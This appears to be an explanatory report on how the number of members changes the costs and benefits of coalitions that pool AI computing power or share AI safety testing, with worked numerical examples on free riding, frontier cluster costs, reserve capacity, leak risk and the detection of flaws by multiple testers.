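# How the number of members affects coalitions that pool AI compute or share safety testing

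## What the coalitions are and how their size is measured

States, companies and public institutes form coalitions around artificial intelligence mainly to pool computing power ("compute") or to share safety testing. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and few governments or universities can pay for that alone. Safety testing checks whether an AI system can, for example, carry out a cyberattack or leak private data.

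In a compute pool, several members fund or contribute AI computing capacity and share its use. One example is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers with EU and national money. Canada joined it on 30 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). A testing coalition is a group that shares the methods, staff, model access or results of AI safety tests. One example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members have finished a first joint guide to good testing practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

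### Machine time and test results

When a Canadian laboratory uses an hour of supercomputer time, a Finnish one cannot use that hour. Economists call such a benefit rival. A published test result is non-rival, because a hundred institutes can read it without using it up. This is the main reason an extra member affects the two kinds of coalition so differently. A new member of a compute pool leaves less for the others unless it brings machines or money, while a new member of a testing coalition can often read all the results without reducing what anyone else gets.

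This contrast has exceptions. Machine time is rival only when the machines are busy, so a new member who uses idle machines takes nothing from the others. Skilled testers' time is rival too, because a week spent on one model cannot be spent on another. A compute pool can also produce something non-rival, such as a jointly trained model that each member can keep a copy of. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI collectively, describes a form of pooling without shared machines, in which each participant does the computation on its own data and contributes to one shared model.

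A second property, independent of the first, is excludability. A benefit is excludable if its owners can withhold it from non-members, as the operator of a supercomputer can by refusing someone an account. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* concludes that closed ownership of compute is the normal outcome and pooling the exception, because an owner can easily meter compute and deny access to it. But excludability also helps a pool once it exists, because members can make access conditional on payment.

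An institute can choose whether its test results are excludable, because it can keep others from using them until it publishes them. Canada's AI safety institute, in a post that AISI summarises, argues for as much openness as possible while holding back sensitive material, such as test data on biological weapons or working methods for breaking a model's safeguards. Material that members hold back in this way is excludable but still non-rival, since ten institutes can use it as easily as two.

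### Coalition value, free riding, best response and commitment

Coalition value is the total benefit that a set of members can secure by acting together, regardless of how they split it. If three states would get 10 each from separate machines and 45 from a joint one, the value of the three-state coalition is 45, and the gain from cooperating is 15.

Free riding means benefiting from what a coalition provides without paying a share of its cost. Suppose a safety test costs the institute that runs it 3.5, and the published result is worth 1 to each of ten institutes, including the one that ran it. Together the ten gain 10 from a test that cost 3.5, but the institute that paid loses 2.5 overall, while the other nine each gain 1 without paying. Each institute therefore wants the test to happen but would prefer that another pay for it.

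A party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others are doing. If two institutes are already testing a new model for cyber risks, a third institute's best response may be to test for something else, or to save its money and wait for the results.

A commitment is a promise that a party cannot easily take back, such as one a state has backed by paying in advance for its part of a machine. A membership commitment binds a party only to join or to stay, so a party can keep it for ten years while contributing almost nothing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses an example from Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. The example is a draft State Department letter to governments, which Reuters reported in August 2026. Under the draft, signing the Pax Silica declaration is a commitment, and signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives"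 whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not determine whether the letter would be sent. The demand as reported concerns which other groups a signatory may belong to, not how much it must contribute.

Commitment also affects the order of moves. If a coalition and the outsiders choose at the same time, each makes its best response to the other (the best-response assumption). If the coalition can bind itself first, the outsiders adapt to its choice (the leadership assumption). Which coalitions are predicted to last depends on which assumption is used.

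### When merging two groups raises the total

When two groups merge, the new coalition should be worth at least as much as the two were separately, because it could carry on doing what they did before. Mathematicians call this property superadditivity and write it as v(A and B together) ≥ v(A) + v(B). The merger may still produce no gain, and whether it produces one depends on where the groups start.

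Suppose two groups each have some computing capacity. Small jobs bring in 1 for every 10 units of capacity. Each large training run needs 100 units at once and brings in 30.

| Capacity of the two groups | Value apart | Value merged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 20 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| 60 and 50 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 30 + 1 = 31 |
| 120 and 110 | 32 + 31 = 63 | 60 + 3 = 63 |

Merging helps only in the middle row, where neither group can reach the threshold alone but the two together can. The case for pooling compute among allies depends on the allies being in that position. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to build shared infrastructure, arguing that the most advanced training runs have become too expensive for academic and open-source groups, start-ups, and nearly all companies except a few technology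 giants and their partners.

Sceptics put today's pools in the top row. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment on Canada's accession. He said that cooperation would make no difference unless it led to construction on a very large scale, given the size of the clusters now being built in the United States. Spending figures give his view some support. Brookings compares the EU's planned programme of AI "gigafactories", about 30 billion euros if all the hoped-for private money arrives, with the more than 700 billion dollars that five American companies may spend in 2026. Still, matching the largest American clusters is only one possible threshold. A pool that aims to build a mid-sized model for hospitals or factories may need far less computing power.

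A merger can also lower the total, because members have to agree on rules and settle disputes. Brookings describes European states still competing over where the machines will stand, who will lead and who will pay. If reaching agreement lowers the total by 4, the merged group in the bottom row ends up with 59, compared with 63 for the two separate groups combined. As a remedy, Brookings proposes a partial merger, in which middle powers would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, compute and testing, and keep control of applications and deployment at home.

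Merging has a different effect on testing coalitions. If two groups already publish everything, each has the other's results before they merge. The merger saves them duplicated work and perhaps makes their methods easier to compare, but gives neither group a result it lacked.

### Why headcount misleads

Counting members gives a state that pays for half a machine the same weight as a state that pays for one rack of it. A list of the testing network's members also doesn't show how much work each one does. In the network's third joint exercise, on AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own), three members ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the exercise as a whole, and other members worked alongside them, according to the Australian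 Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

Political scientists met the same problem when they tried to count parties in parliaments where two large ones sat beside a dozen tiny ones. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, proposed a measure that carries over directly to coalitions. Take each member's share of the total contribution, square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the sum:

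effective size = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Because squaring shrinks a small share far more than a large one, the effective size equals the headcount only when all members contribute equally. Otherwise, it is lower.

Suppose four members contribute 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The squares of these shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, and 1 / 0.30 is about 3.3. Contributions are therefore as spread out as they would be among 3.3 equal members, which is close to the actual count of four. Now suppose a coalition has ten members, and one contributes 75 percent while the other nine contribute about 2.8 percent each. The large member's squared share is 0.5625, and the other nine squares add up to about 0.007. The total is about 0.569, and 1 / 0.569 is about 1.8, so contributions are more concentrated in this coalition than in one with two equal members.

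Effective size can fall when a new member joins. Four states that contribute 25 units each have an effective size of 4. If a fifth joins with 300 units, the total rises from 100 to 400, but the effective size drops to about 1.7. This happens because the measure describes how evenly members contribute and doesn't include their total contribution.

Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* also points out that very different line-ups can produce the same figure, so nobody should read it as the actual number of parties. The same is true of coalitions. An effective size of 3 can describe three equal members, a group in which one member contributes half and three others a sixth each, or, very nearly, a group of 23 in which one member contributes 57 percent and the rest about 2 percent each. The easiest way for a planner to tell these apart is to ask for the largest single share as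 well.

A coalition's effective size also depends on which contribution is counted. If one state supplies 5 percent of the money and half of the experienced testers, the effective size will be different for money than for testers.

### Three questions about the right size

The right size for a coalition can mean the size that produces the most in total, the size that is best for its current members, or a stable size, at which no member gains by leaving alone and no outsider gains by joining alone. These three sizes can differ.

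In a simple example, the states in a compute pool share one machine. Access is worth 12 to each member, and the members split the machine's cost of 16 equally. Each member also loses 1 in waiting time and administration for every member in the pool, including itself. A state outside the pool pays nothing and gets nothing. With n members, each member's net gain is 12 − 16/n − n.

| Members | Net gain per member | Total net gain |
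|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 19 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 11 | −0.5 | −5 |

Each member gains the most when the pool has four members, but the total gain peaks at six. When a fifth state joins, it gains 3.8 and the four founders lose 0.2 each, so the group as a whole gains 3. If any state may join, the pool grows past six. A seventh state gains 2.7 by entering, so it joins even though the other six together lose more than that. States keep joining until there are ten, because an eleventh would lose by joining. By then, free entry has eliminated most of the pool's value.

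Biologists worked this out for animal groups. In R. M. Sibly's 1983 model, as J.-F. Gerard and colleagues explain in their work on deer, an animal that joins a group already at or above its best size benefits itself but harms the others, which is why later models let members drive newcomers off. *Conflict-Mediated Group Size Regulation* (Schniter, 2026) compares what each insider loses by letting a newcomer in with what the insiders lose by keeping newcomers out. If they would lose more by admitting newcomers, the group stays at the size that suits its members. If they would lose more by excluding them, the group outgrows that size and eventually splits. In the example above, the four founders would turn a fifth state away only if each lost less than 0.2 by refusing. Schniter's theory is about fishes, primates and human foragers, and it applies only in part to governments, which can easily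 refuse a log-in but may lose a lot by offending an ally.

When everyone can read the test results, members instead have a reason to leave the coalition. In the earlier example of ten institutes, each test costs 3.5 and gives every institute a benefit of 1. Assume that each member of a coalition runs one test whenever the members as a group gain from testing. If all ten join, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, which is the best outcome both in total and for any member. But a member that left could still read the other nine results, worth 9, without running a test. The only stable coalition that does any testing has four members, each with a net gain of 0.5. None of the four leaves, because the remaining three would together get 3 from each test at a cost of 3.5, so they would stop testing. If those three had to keep testing, the fourth would leave.

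## What each added member brings to a compute pool

A new member can help a compute pool by contributing money towards a machine that the others cannot afford, by having demand that peaks at different times from theirs, and by making the pool's orders with chip suppliers larger. The value of each depends on how many members the pool already has. Every new member also brings drawbacks, such as longer negotiations and more people who could leak a secret, and beyond some pool size these outweigh the benefits.

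### The minimum cost of a frontier cluster

Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are each trained on a cluster of linked chips. A pool with half as many chips could train for twice as long, but the leading developers would have moved on to larger models by the time it finished. Training at the frontier therefore has a minimum cost at any given date.

Suppose a project needs at least 20 billion dollars and each member can contribute up to 3 billion. Six members can raise only 18 billion. A seventh brings the total to 21 billion and makes the project possible. An eighth only lowers each member's share of the cost, from 2.86 billion to 2.5 billion. When a twentieth member joins, the others save only about 50 million each.

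In practice, the threshold is less sharp. A laboratory also needs chips for experiments and failed attempts, so chips beyond the minimum for one successful run are still useful. A pool that falls short of that minimum may still end up with good datasets and experienced engineers.

Estimates of the minimum differ widely, but they all rise fast. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Paris Peace Forum, proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. It projects the cost of the leading training run and the leading cluster in each year to 2028. The last column below adds a calculation of how many members the cluster would need if each paid 1.5 billion dollars.

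| Year | Leading training run ($ billion) | Leading cluster ($ billion) | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 14 |

On these figures, a pool has to almost double either its membership or what each member pays every year. The projection starts from estimates for two models from the company xAI and assumes past growth continues, at 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. It leaves out salaries, and the memo repeats the research group Epoch AI's warning that the method has significant limitations. Other forecasts are higher. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expected training runs of 5 to 10 billion dollars by 2026, at least four times the memo's figure for that year.

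In September 2024, Haydn Belfield gave cost ranges by model generation instead of by year in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The later rows are forecasts, in 2023 dollars.

| Generation | Training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
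| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |

A training cluster costs about ten times as much as a training run on it, and both costs rise tenfold with each generation. Belfield uses this to argue that even the United States would gain from including allies, because several governments could share the debt. His proposed partnership would also draw on resources that money cannot quickly buy. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea dominate much of chip production, Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. A member that supplies something the pool lacks can add more than several members that contribute only money.

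### Why training gains more from pooling than use

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, but printing costs rise with each reader.

Suppose a training run costs 6.6 billion dollars and each country then spends 1 billion running the model for its own people. A country acting alone pays 7.6 billion. If ten countries split the training cost equally, each pays 0.66 billion for training and still spends 1 billion running the model, for a total of 1.66 billion. Pooling cuts each country's training cost by 90% but doesn't reduce the cost of running the model. Each country can run its own copy at home without the others' permission.

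Most of this saving comes from the first few partners. If partners split the cost equally, each saves two thirds of the cost of training alone in a group of three, three quarters in a group of four, and 90 percent in a group of ten. Taylor and Tan estimate in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* that laboratories could redirect up to 70 percent of their spending on pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, if they shared it. A group of three or four could save about that much.

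Some pools do exist for everyday use. The same article describes a coalition that runs Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland, on machines in countries including Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia. Adding members to such a pool doesn't spread out the cost of use, since they also bring more questions to answer, but it can save on spare capacity.

### Smaller reserves for busy periods

A computing service needs a reserve of capacity beyond its average load, or users will have to wait whenever demand rises. A common rule sets this reserve in proportion to the square root of the load. Suppose each member has an average load of 100 units and keeps a reserve of twice the square root of its load. Alone, it needs 100 + 2 × √100 = 120 units. Four members together have a load of 400 units and need a reserve of 2 × √400 = 40 units, or 10 each instead of 20.

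| Members | Combined load | Combined reserve | Reserve per member | Capacity per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| 4 | 400 | 40 | 10 | 110 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 80 | 5 | 105 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 160 | 2.5 | 102.5 |

The reserve per member shrinks as the pool grows because members are often busy at different hours. Halving it takes four times as many members, and capacity per member cannot fall below 100, so this kind of pooling saves at most a sixth of the 120 units. A late joiner saves existing members little capacity. When a sixteenth member joins, the reserve needed for each of the other fifteen falls from 5.2 units to 5.0, while the newcomer's own falls from 20 to 5.

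All this assumes that members' demands rise and fall independently. If they tend to peak together, for example before a shared conference deadline, the saving is smaller. With a correlation of r between any two members' demands, the reserve per member becomes 20 × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n). At r = 0.25, sixteen members need 10.9 units each instead of 5, and the figure stays above 10 however many members join. For everyday use, a pool saves more by adding a member in a distant time zone than one that works the same hours.

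Pooling can also hurt a member that already has a comfortable reserve of servers. *Partial Server Pooling in Redundancy Systems* (Mete, Manjunath and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two providers. The first has 20 servers, of which 16 are busy on average, and the second has 30, of which 28 are busy. When the providers operate separately, the probability that a customer has to wait is 0.25 at the first and 0.62 at the second. If they merge, it is 0.28 for everyone, which is much better for the second provider's customers but slightly worse for the first's.

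The square-root rule explains why. The first provider's reserve of 4 servers equals the square root of its load, while the second's reserve of 2 is only about 0.4 times the square root of its load. The merged reserve of 6 is about 0.9 times the square root of the combined load, so the first provider has a smaller safety margin than it had alone.

Mete and colleagues propose that each provider put only some of its servers into the common pool. In their model, a copy of each job joins the queue at every server allowed to run it. If the system cancels the other copies as soon as one starts, they conjecture that at least one of the two providers shares everything in any efficient agreement, but full sharing by both may not be acceptable. If the copies run until one finishes, full sharing is best for both providers. This second result assumes that copies of the same job take independent lengths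 of time, which is rarely true of AI jobs.

The queueing model suits a service that receives many short requests. It suits frontier training poorly, because one run can occupy a whole cluster for months and planners schedule it in advance.

### A larger order

A pool that buys for all its members places a larger order than any of them would alone, and suppliers may offer it a lower price or an earlier delivery date. Belfield expects that other buyers will already have ordered the current generation of chips by the time a group of governments agrees on a project. He suggests that the project instead make an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy the next generation before it is available.

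Brookings suggests that members buy chips jointly, keep stocks in case supplies stop, and use their governments' existing purchasing budgets. Public authorities in the EU buy about 2 trillion euros of goods, works and services a year, 200 times the 10 billion euros in public money behind the planned gigafactories. If governments promised even a small part of that spending in advance, suppliers could borrow against the expected income. An added member contributes to this only if its promise is binding, so four governments that have signed commitments will persuade a supplier more than twenty that only intend to buy.

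Brookings does not estimate the discount, but chip makers would probably offer only a modest one. Even the full gigafactory programme, at about 35 billion dollars, equals only 5 percent of what the five large American companies may spend in 2026. A pool of this size would be a valued customer but probably could not set terms.

### Costs that grow with membership

Each new member brings its own budget cycle and usually a national company it wants to favour. The number of pairs of members also rises from six with four members to 190 with twenty, though not every pair has to negotiate separately. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company jointly backed by several governments and advises starting it with "four labs, not twenty". It cites the satellite system Galileo, where disagreements among EU states and repeated budget problems prolonged development. Airbus began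 with France and Germany, and Britain and Spain joined later.

Security also gets harder, since each member adds people who know the pool's secrets. If each member had an independent 2 percent chance a year of leaking a model's design, the yearly risk of a leak would be about 8 percent for a pool of four and about 33 percent for a pool of twenty. Belfield worries about the precedent of Klaus Fuchs, the British citizen who passed secrets of the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Belfield would keep the clusters in the United States under the protection of its security agencies, which limits the risk but also what the other members control.

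Most pools need American chips, so they need American permission. According to Brookings, the US government could attach licence conditions to advanced chips or tighten the rules on who may use them through the cloud. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A shared machine could likewise be suspended for every member if its operator had to exclude one member's researchers and could not tell them apart from the rest.

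Outside governments may also press members over trade or military cooperation. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that only a committed bloc could hope to resist such pressure. Adding countries gives the bloc more resources but makes it less cohesive.

Members also have to decide where to put the machines. Governments like to see their money spent at home, but splitting a cluster across sites slows it down. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. If a $20 billion cluster slowed down by the same factor, it would do the work of one costing roughly $9 billion to $12 billion. These figures are only a rough guide, because frontier models are far larger than the one in that experiment and newer methods may lose less. Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrating the machines still has some advantage, and they recommend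 having fewer core sites than members.

Delay may be the largest of these costs, because the minimum keeps rising while the members negotiate. The EU announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025, opened the tender in July 2026 and expects the first sites to operate around mid-2028. If the cost of a leading cluster grows by 1.9 times a year, it rises more than eightfold between the announcement and mid-2028.

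### Where another member stops paying

A simple model can combine these gains and costs. Take the members from the reserve example, each with a load of 100 units, and let every unit of reserve saved be worth 1. Each doubling of the pool earns a discount worth 1 to each member. A joint frontier model requires eight members and is worth 15 to each of them after its cost. Against this, each member loses 1 for every other member it has to deal with. With n members, the net gain of each is

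20 × (1 − 1/√n) + log₂ n + 15 (only if n is at least 8) − (n − 1).

| Members | Reserve saved | Discount | Joint model | Cost of dealing with others | Net gain per member | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 3 | 9.0 | 36 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 5 | 9.4 | 57 |
| 7 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 0 | 6 | 9.2 | 65 |
| 8 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 15 | 7 | 23.9 | 191 |
| 12 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 15 | 11 | 21.8 | 262 |
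| 20 | 15.5 | 4.3 | 15 | 19 | 15.8 | 317 |
| 21 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 15 | 20 | 15.0 | 316 |

The gain per member has two peaks. It rises until there are six members, but a seventh would leave the others slightly worse off. A pool that admits one state at a time, and only when existing members gain immediately, would therefore stop at six, even though each member would gain more than twice as much in a pool of eight. To reach eight, the six would have to admit two states together, or admit the seventh in the expectation of an eighth.

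As in the earlier example of a shared machine, each new member from the ninth on leaves the existing members slightly worse off but still raises the total benefit, in this case until there are twenty members. Adding a ninth member therefore benefits the group as a whole, but it benefits the first eight only if the newcomer compensates them.

The prices in this example are invented, and different assumptions can change the results. If dealing with each of the other members costs 2 instead of 1, the total peaks at ten members instead of twenty, but the best size for the members stays at eight. If the minimum for the joint model rises to twelve members' worth of capacity, each member of a pool of eight gets 8.9 instead of 23.9, so a pool that is the right size for one year's cluster can be too small for the next year's.

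### Can mid-sized economies reach the minimum?

The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Their data for October 2025 showed the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined, about a fourteenth of the American figure. They nevertheless conclude that existing and planned machines would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment.

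Its cost projection puts a leading cluster at 20.6 billion dollars in 2028. The gigafactory programme's 35 billion would more than cover that, but the programme allows for up to seven sites. An equal split among seven would give each about 5 billion, less than the 2026 figure, so the Europeans could afford a leading cluster in 2028 only if they put about three fifths of the money into it. Two thirds of the total also depends on private investors, and the public part, about 12 billion dollars, is well below the projected cost.

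The timetable has also slipped. The memo's forecast in November 2025 was five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. If the minimum in 2028 is near 100 billion dollars, the top of Belfield's range for the GPT-6 generation, even combining the whole programme at one site would not be enough.

Comparing the programme with the American companies' total spending understates the pool's strength in training, because some of that spending goes on data centres that serve customers, and a training pool could leave that work to its members. Still, each company can afford several clusters and recover from a failed training run, while the pool might have money for only one cluster.

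To produce a frontier model, a pool needs leading researchers as well as chips. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant computing power, partly because it had too few of them. They hope a pool could recruit from the 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers who come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have already moved to American companies, whom the pool would have to persuade to leave.

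Reaching the frontier may be possible for less money. The memo cites the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, whose models came close to the frontier at lower cost. Better methods lower the minimum cost for everyone, though, and the leaders can adopt them too. Tan and colleagues would delay frontier training because they think a frontier model costing $2 billion is the wrong first product when good open models already exist. They would start with two laboratories, a team of ten and about $150,000 of computing time, and build demand first. The first members would then have something to show long before the pool could afford a large cluster.

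### The objection that the pool stays behind

Some critics think a joint frontier project is a mistake. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht calls middle powers "exceedingly unlikely" to develop frontier systems of their own. He expects their lag of roughly four months to grow, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, and recommends that they build data centres quickly and offer them in exchange for access to American models. Chatham House similarly regards deliberate alignment with either the United States or China as the most coherent course for many middle powers. On this view, an added member brings little to a joint frontier project because no coalition of realistic size would catch up.

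Supporters reply that the pool doesn't have to catch up. Brookings concedes that no coalition of middle powers can approach American spending and sets a lower aim of enough capacity to keep a choice of suppliers and some bargaining power. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that even a minimal fallback turns dependence into a relationship that both sides have to negotiate.

A second-best model can save a country money even if nobody there uses it, because it limits what the supplier of a better model can charge. Suppose an American model is worth 100 a year to a country that has no alternative. The supplier could charge almost 100 before the country chose to do without it. If the country already has access to the pool's own model, and that model is worth 60, the supplier can charge no more than 40. The pool's model has then saved the country up to 60 a year.

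This reply lowers the minimum but doesn't remove it, because a fallback too weak to replace the American model gives no leverage. It also makes the growing lag the central issue, because if the pool's model falls so far behind that it is worth only 30, the supplier can charge 70. The lower aim is still expensive. Brookings expects an effort focused on robotics and industry to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can supply tens of billions.

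The fallback would itself run on foreign hardware. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings proposes as a starting point, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A pool built this way would protect its members if an American company withdrew a model, but less well if Washington stopped chip sales. The installed machines could keep running, but the pool could not easily replace or expand them.

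## What each added member brings to shared safety testing

A testing coalition can gain from a new member that brings only a few people if they find flaws the existing testers miss, whereas a compute pool gains little from a member that brings no money, machines or other scarce resource. How much the testing coalition gains depends on how alike the testers are and on the kind of work they share.

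### How many more flaws a larger group finds

Suppose a model has a flaw that lets users extract private data, and each institute that tests the model has a 20 percent chance of finding it. One institute has a 0.8 chance of missing the flaw, and two working independently have a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of both missing it. With n independent institutes, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

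| Testers | Chance that at least one finds the flaw | Added by the last tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 | 36% | 16 points |
| 3 | 49% | 12.8 points |
| 5 | 67% | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 89% | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 99% | 0.3 points |

Three testers are more than twice as likely as one to find the flaw, but the tenth adds less than 3 percentage points. The gains shrink even faster for flaws that are easy to find. If each tester has a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw, three testers have an 87.5 percent chance, and the tenth adds only 0.1 points. If each has a 2 percent chance, the tenth adds 1.7 points, nearly as much as the first. A large coalition is therefore most useful for finding flaws that almost every tester misses.

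### Blind spots that all testers share

The formula assumes that one tester's failure to find a flaw doesn't change the chance that the next will find it. In practice, testers often use the same public test questions and software, and may all have the same limited access to a model. They then tend to miss the same flaws.

Suppose 40 percent of a model's flaws appear only when users write in languages that none of the testers speaks. Adding more testers who don't speak those languages cannot raise the share of flaws found above 60 percent. If each tester independently has a 20 percent chance of finding each of the other flaws, ten testers find about 54 percent of all flaws and twenty find about 59 percent.

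Now suppose the coalition can also recruit testers who speak the missing languages. For simplicity, assume each has a 20 percent chance of finding any given flaw in the blind spot and no chance of finding flaws outside it.

| Testers | Share of all flaws found |
|---|---|
| 10 of the original kind | 53.6% |
| 20 of the original kind | 59.3% |
| 9 of the original kind and 1 new speaker | 59.9% |
| 6 of the original kind and 4 new speakers | 67.9% |

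Replacing one of the ten testers with someone who speaks the missing languages helps slightly more than adding ten testers like the originals. Diversity therefore matters more than headcount here, although a coalition rarely knows in advance which kind of tester it lacks.

Even a partial weakness slows progress if all testers share it. If each tester has a 0.35 chance of finding each flaw in one half of the set and a 0.05 chance for each flaw in the other half, the average is still 0.2. But ten testers find only 69 percent of the flaws instead of 89 percent, because they keep finding the same easy ones.

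Comparing the testers' lists doesn't reveal a blind spot either. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and a coalition can do the same with flaws. If two testers find 20 flaws each and 4 are on both lists, the second tester has found a fifth of the first tester's flaws. It has therefore probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. But suppose that 40 of the 100 flaws lie in a shared blind spot and each tester finds a third of the other 60. Each list will still have 20 flaws, but about 7 will be on both, and the same calculation will give a total of a little under 60. The testers would conclude that together they had found more than half of the flaws, when they had found about a third.

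### When efforts add up and when one tester decides

In some testing work, each member's effort adds to the total. If ten institutes each check a model's safety in a different language, the coalition covers ten languages, and an eleventh institute adds another.

In other tasks, the result depends on the best team. Only one team has to work out how to break a model's safeguards, and once it has explained the method, weaker teams' attempts at the same problem add nothing. A larger coalition helps with these tasks because it is more likely to include a very good team.

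If ten institutes hold the same confidential test questions, the questions are only as safe as they are at the most careless institute. Economists call this a weakest-link case, as distinct from summation and best-shot cases.

Adding institutes raises the expected skill of the best one and lowers that of the weakest. Suppose each institute's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. With n institutes, the expected skill of the best is 100 × n/(n + 1), and that of the weakest is 100/(n + 1).

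| Institutes | Sum of skills | Best institute | Weakest institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 150 | 75 | 25 |
| 10 | 500 | 91 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 95 | 5 |

Going from ten members to twenty doubles the members' total contribution, barely improves the best single contribution and almost halves the weakest. A coalition can therefore be too small for one of its tasks and too large for another. But it doesn't have to assign every task to every member. In a coalition of ten, all the members could test different languages while only the three most careful institutes hold the secret test questions.

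Many projects combine these tasks. AISI summarises advice from France's AI evaluation institute that testers with little time or money should begin with light tests and look deeper only where those show a signal. In a coalition, many members could share the light tests, where efforts add up, and pass anything suspicious to the strongest specialist.

### Leaks, duplicated work and low common standards

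Testers may need to see confidential details of a model, such as how its safeguards work. If each member has a 2 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, the figure used earlier for compute pools, ten members have an 18 percent chance of at least one leak that year. If only three members see the details, the chance falls to 6 percent.

Members may also repeat each other's work. Suppose ten institutes can each check 100 of 1,000 possible scenarios. If they divide the list, they cover all 1,000. If each chooses at random, they cover about 650, because some scenarios get several checks and others get none. The loss depends on how reliable each check is. If one check always reveals a flaw, the uncoordinated group finds 65 percent of the flaws instead of 100 percent. If a check reveals a flaw only 20 percent of the time, the group finds 18 percent instead of 20 percent. Duplication hardly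 matters in that case because a second check of the same scenario is almost as useful as a first check of a new one.

Adding members also increases the number of false alarms. If each tester has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a given safe feature as dangerous, ten testers have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one such report. Someone has to check each report, and a developer that receives many false ones may start to ignore accurate ones.

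Agreement on a common standard gets harder as well. Suppose three companies would accept at most 10, 6 and 3 weeks of testing before each release. If all three must agree, the standard will be 3 weeks. If a fourth company joins and will accept only 1 week, the standard falls to 1. This does no direct harm if the standard is a minimum, because the first company can still test for 10 weeks. But if customers or regulators treat the minimum as sufficient, the first company gets no credit for its other 9 weeks and may stop doing them.

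These costs limit how many testers are worth having. Suppose finding a serious flaw is worth 100 and each tester costs 5 in staff time, security and administration. In the example without a blind spot, the seventh tester adds 5.2 and the eighth 4.2, so the best number is seven. If 40 percent of flaws lie in a shared blind spot, the fourth tester adds 6.1 and the fifth 4.9, so the coalition should stop at four. A fifth tester that can find flaws in the blind spot would add 8, so it would still be worth having.

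### What outsiders can be denied

A coalition can withhold some of what it produces from non-members, but not all of it.

| Output | Can members withhold it? |
|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | Yes, if its developer agrees |
| Dangerous test data and methods for breaking safeguards | Yes, unless someone leaks them |
| Early warning of a flaw | Yes, until someone publishes it |
| A certificate that a model has passed | Yes, but this matters only if buyers or regulators ask for one |
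| Published results and methods | No |
| The greater safety of a public model after its developer fixes a flaw | No |

The last row shows why secrecy can't fully prevent free riding. Ten institutes might keep every result to themselves, but if the developer fixes a flaw they found, everyone who uses the model benefits, including people in countries that paid nothing.

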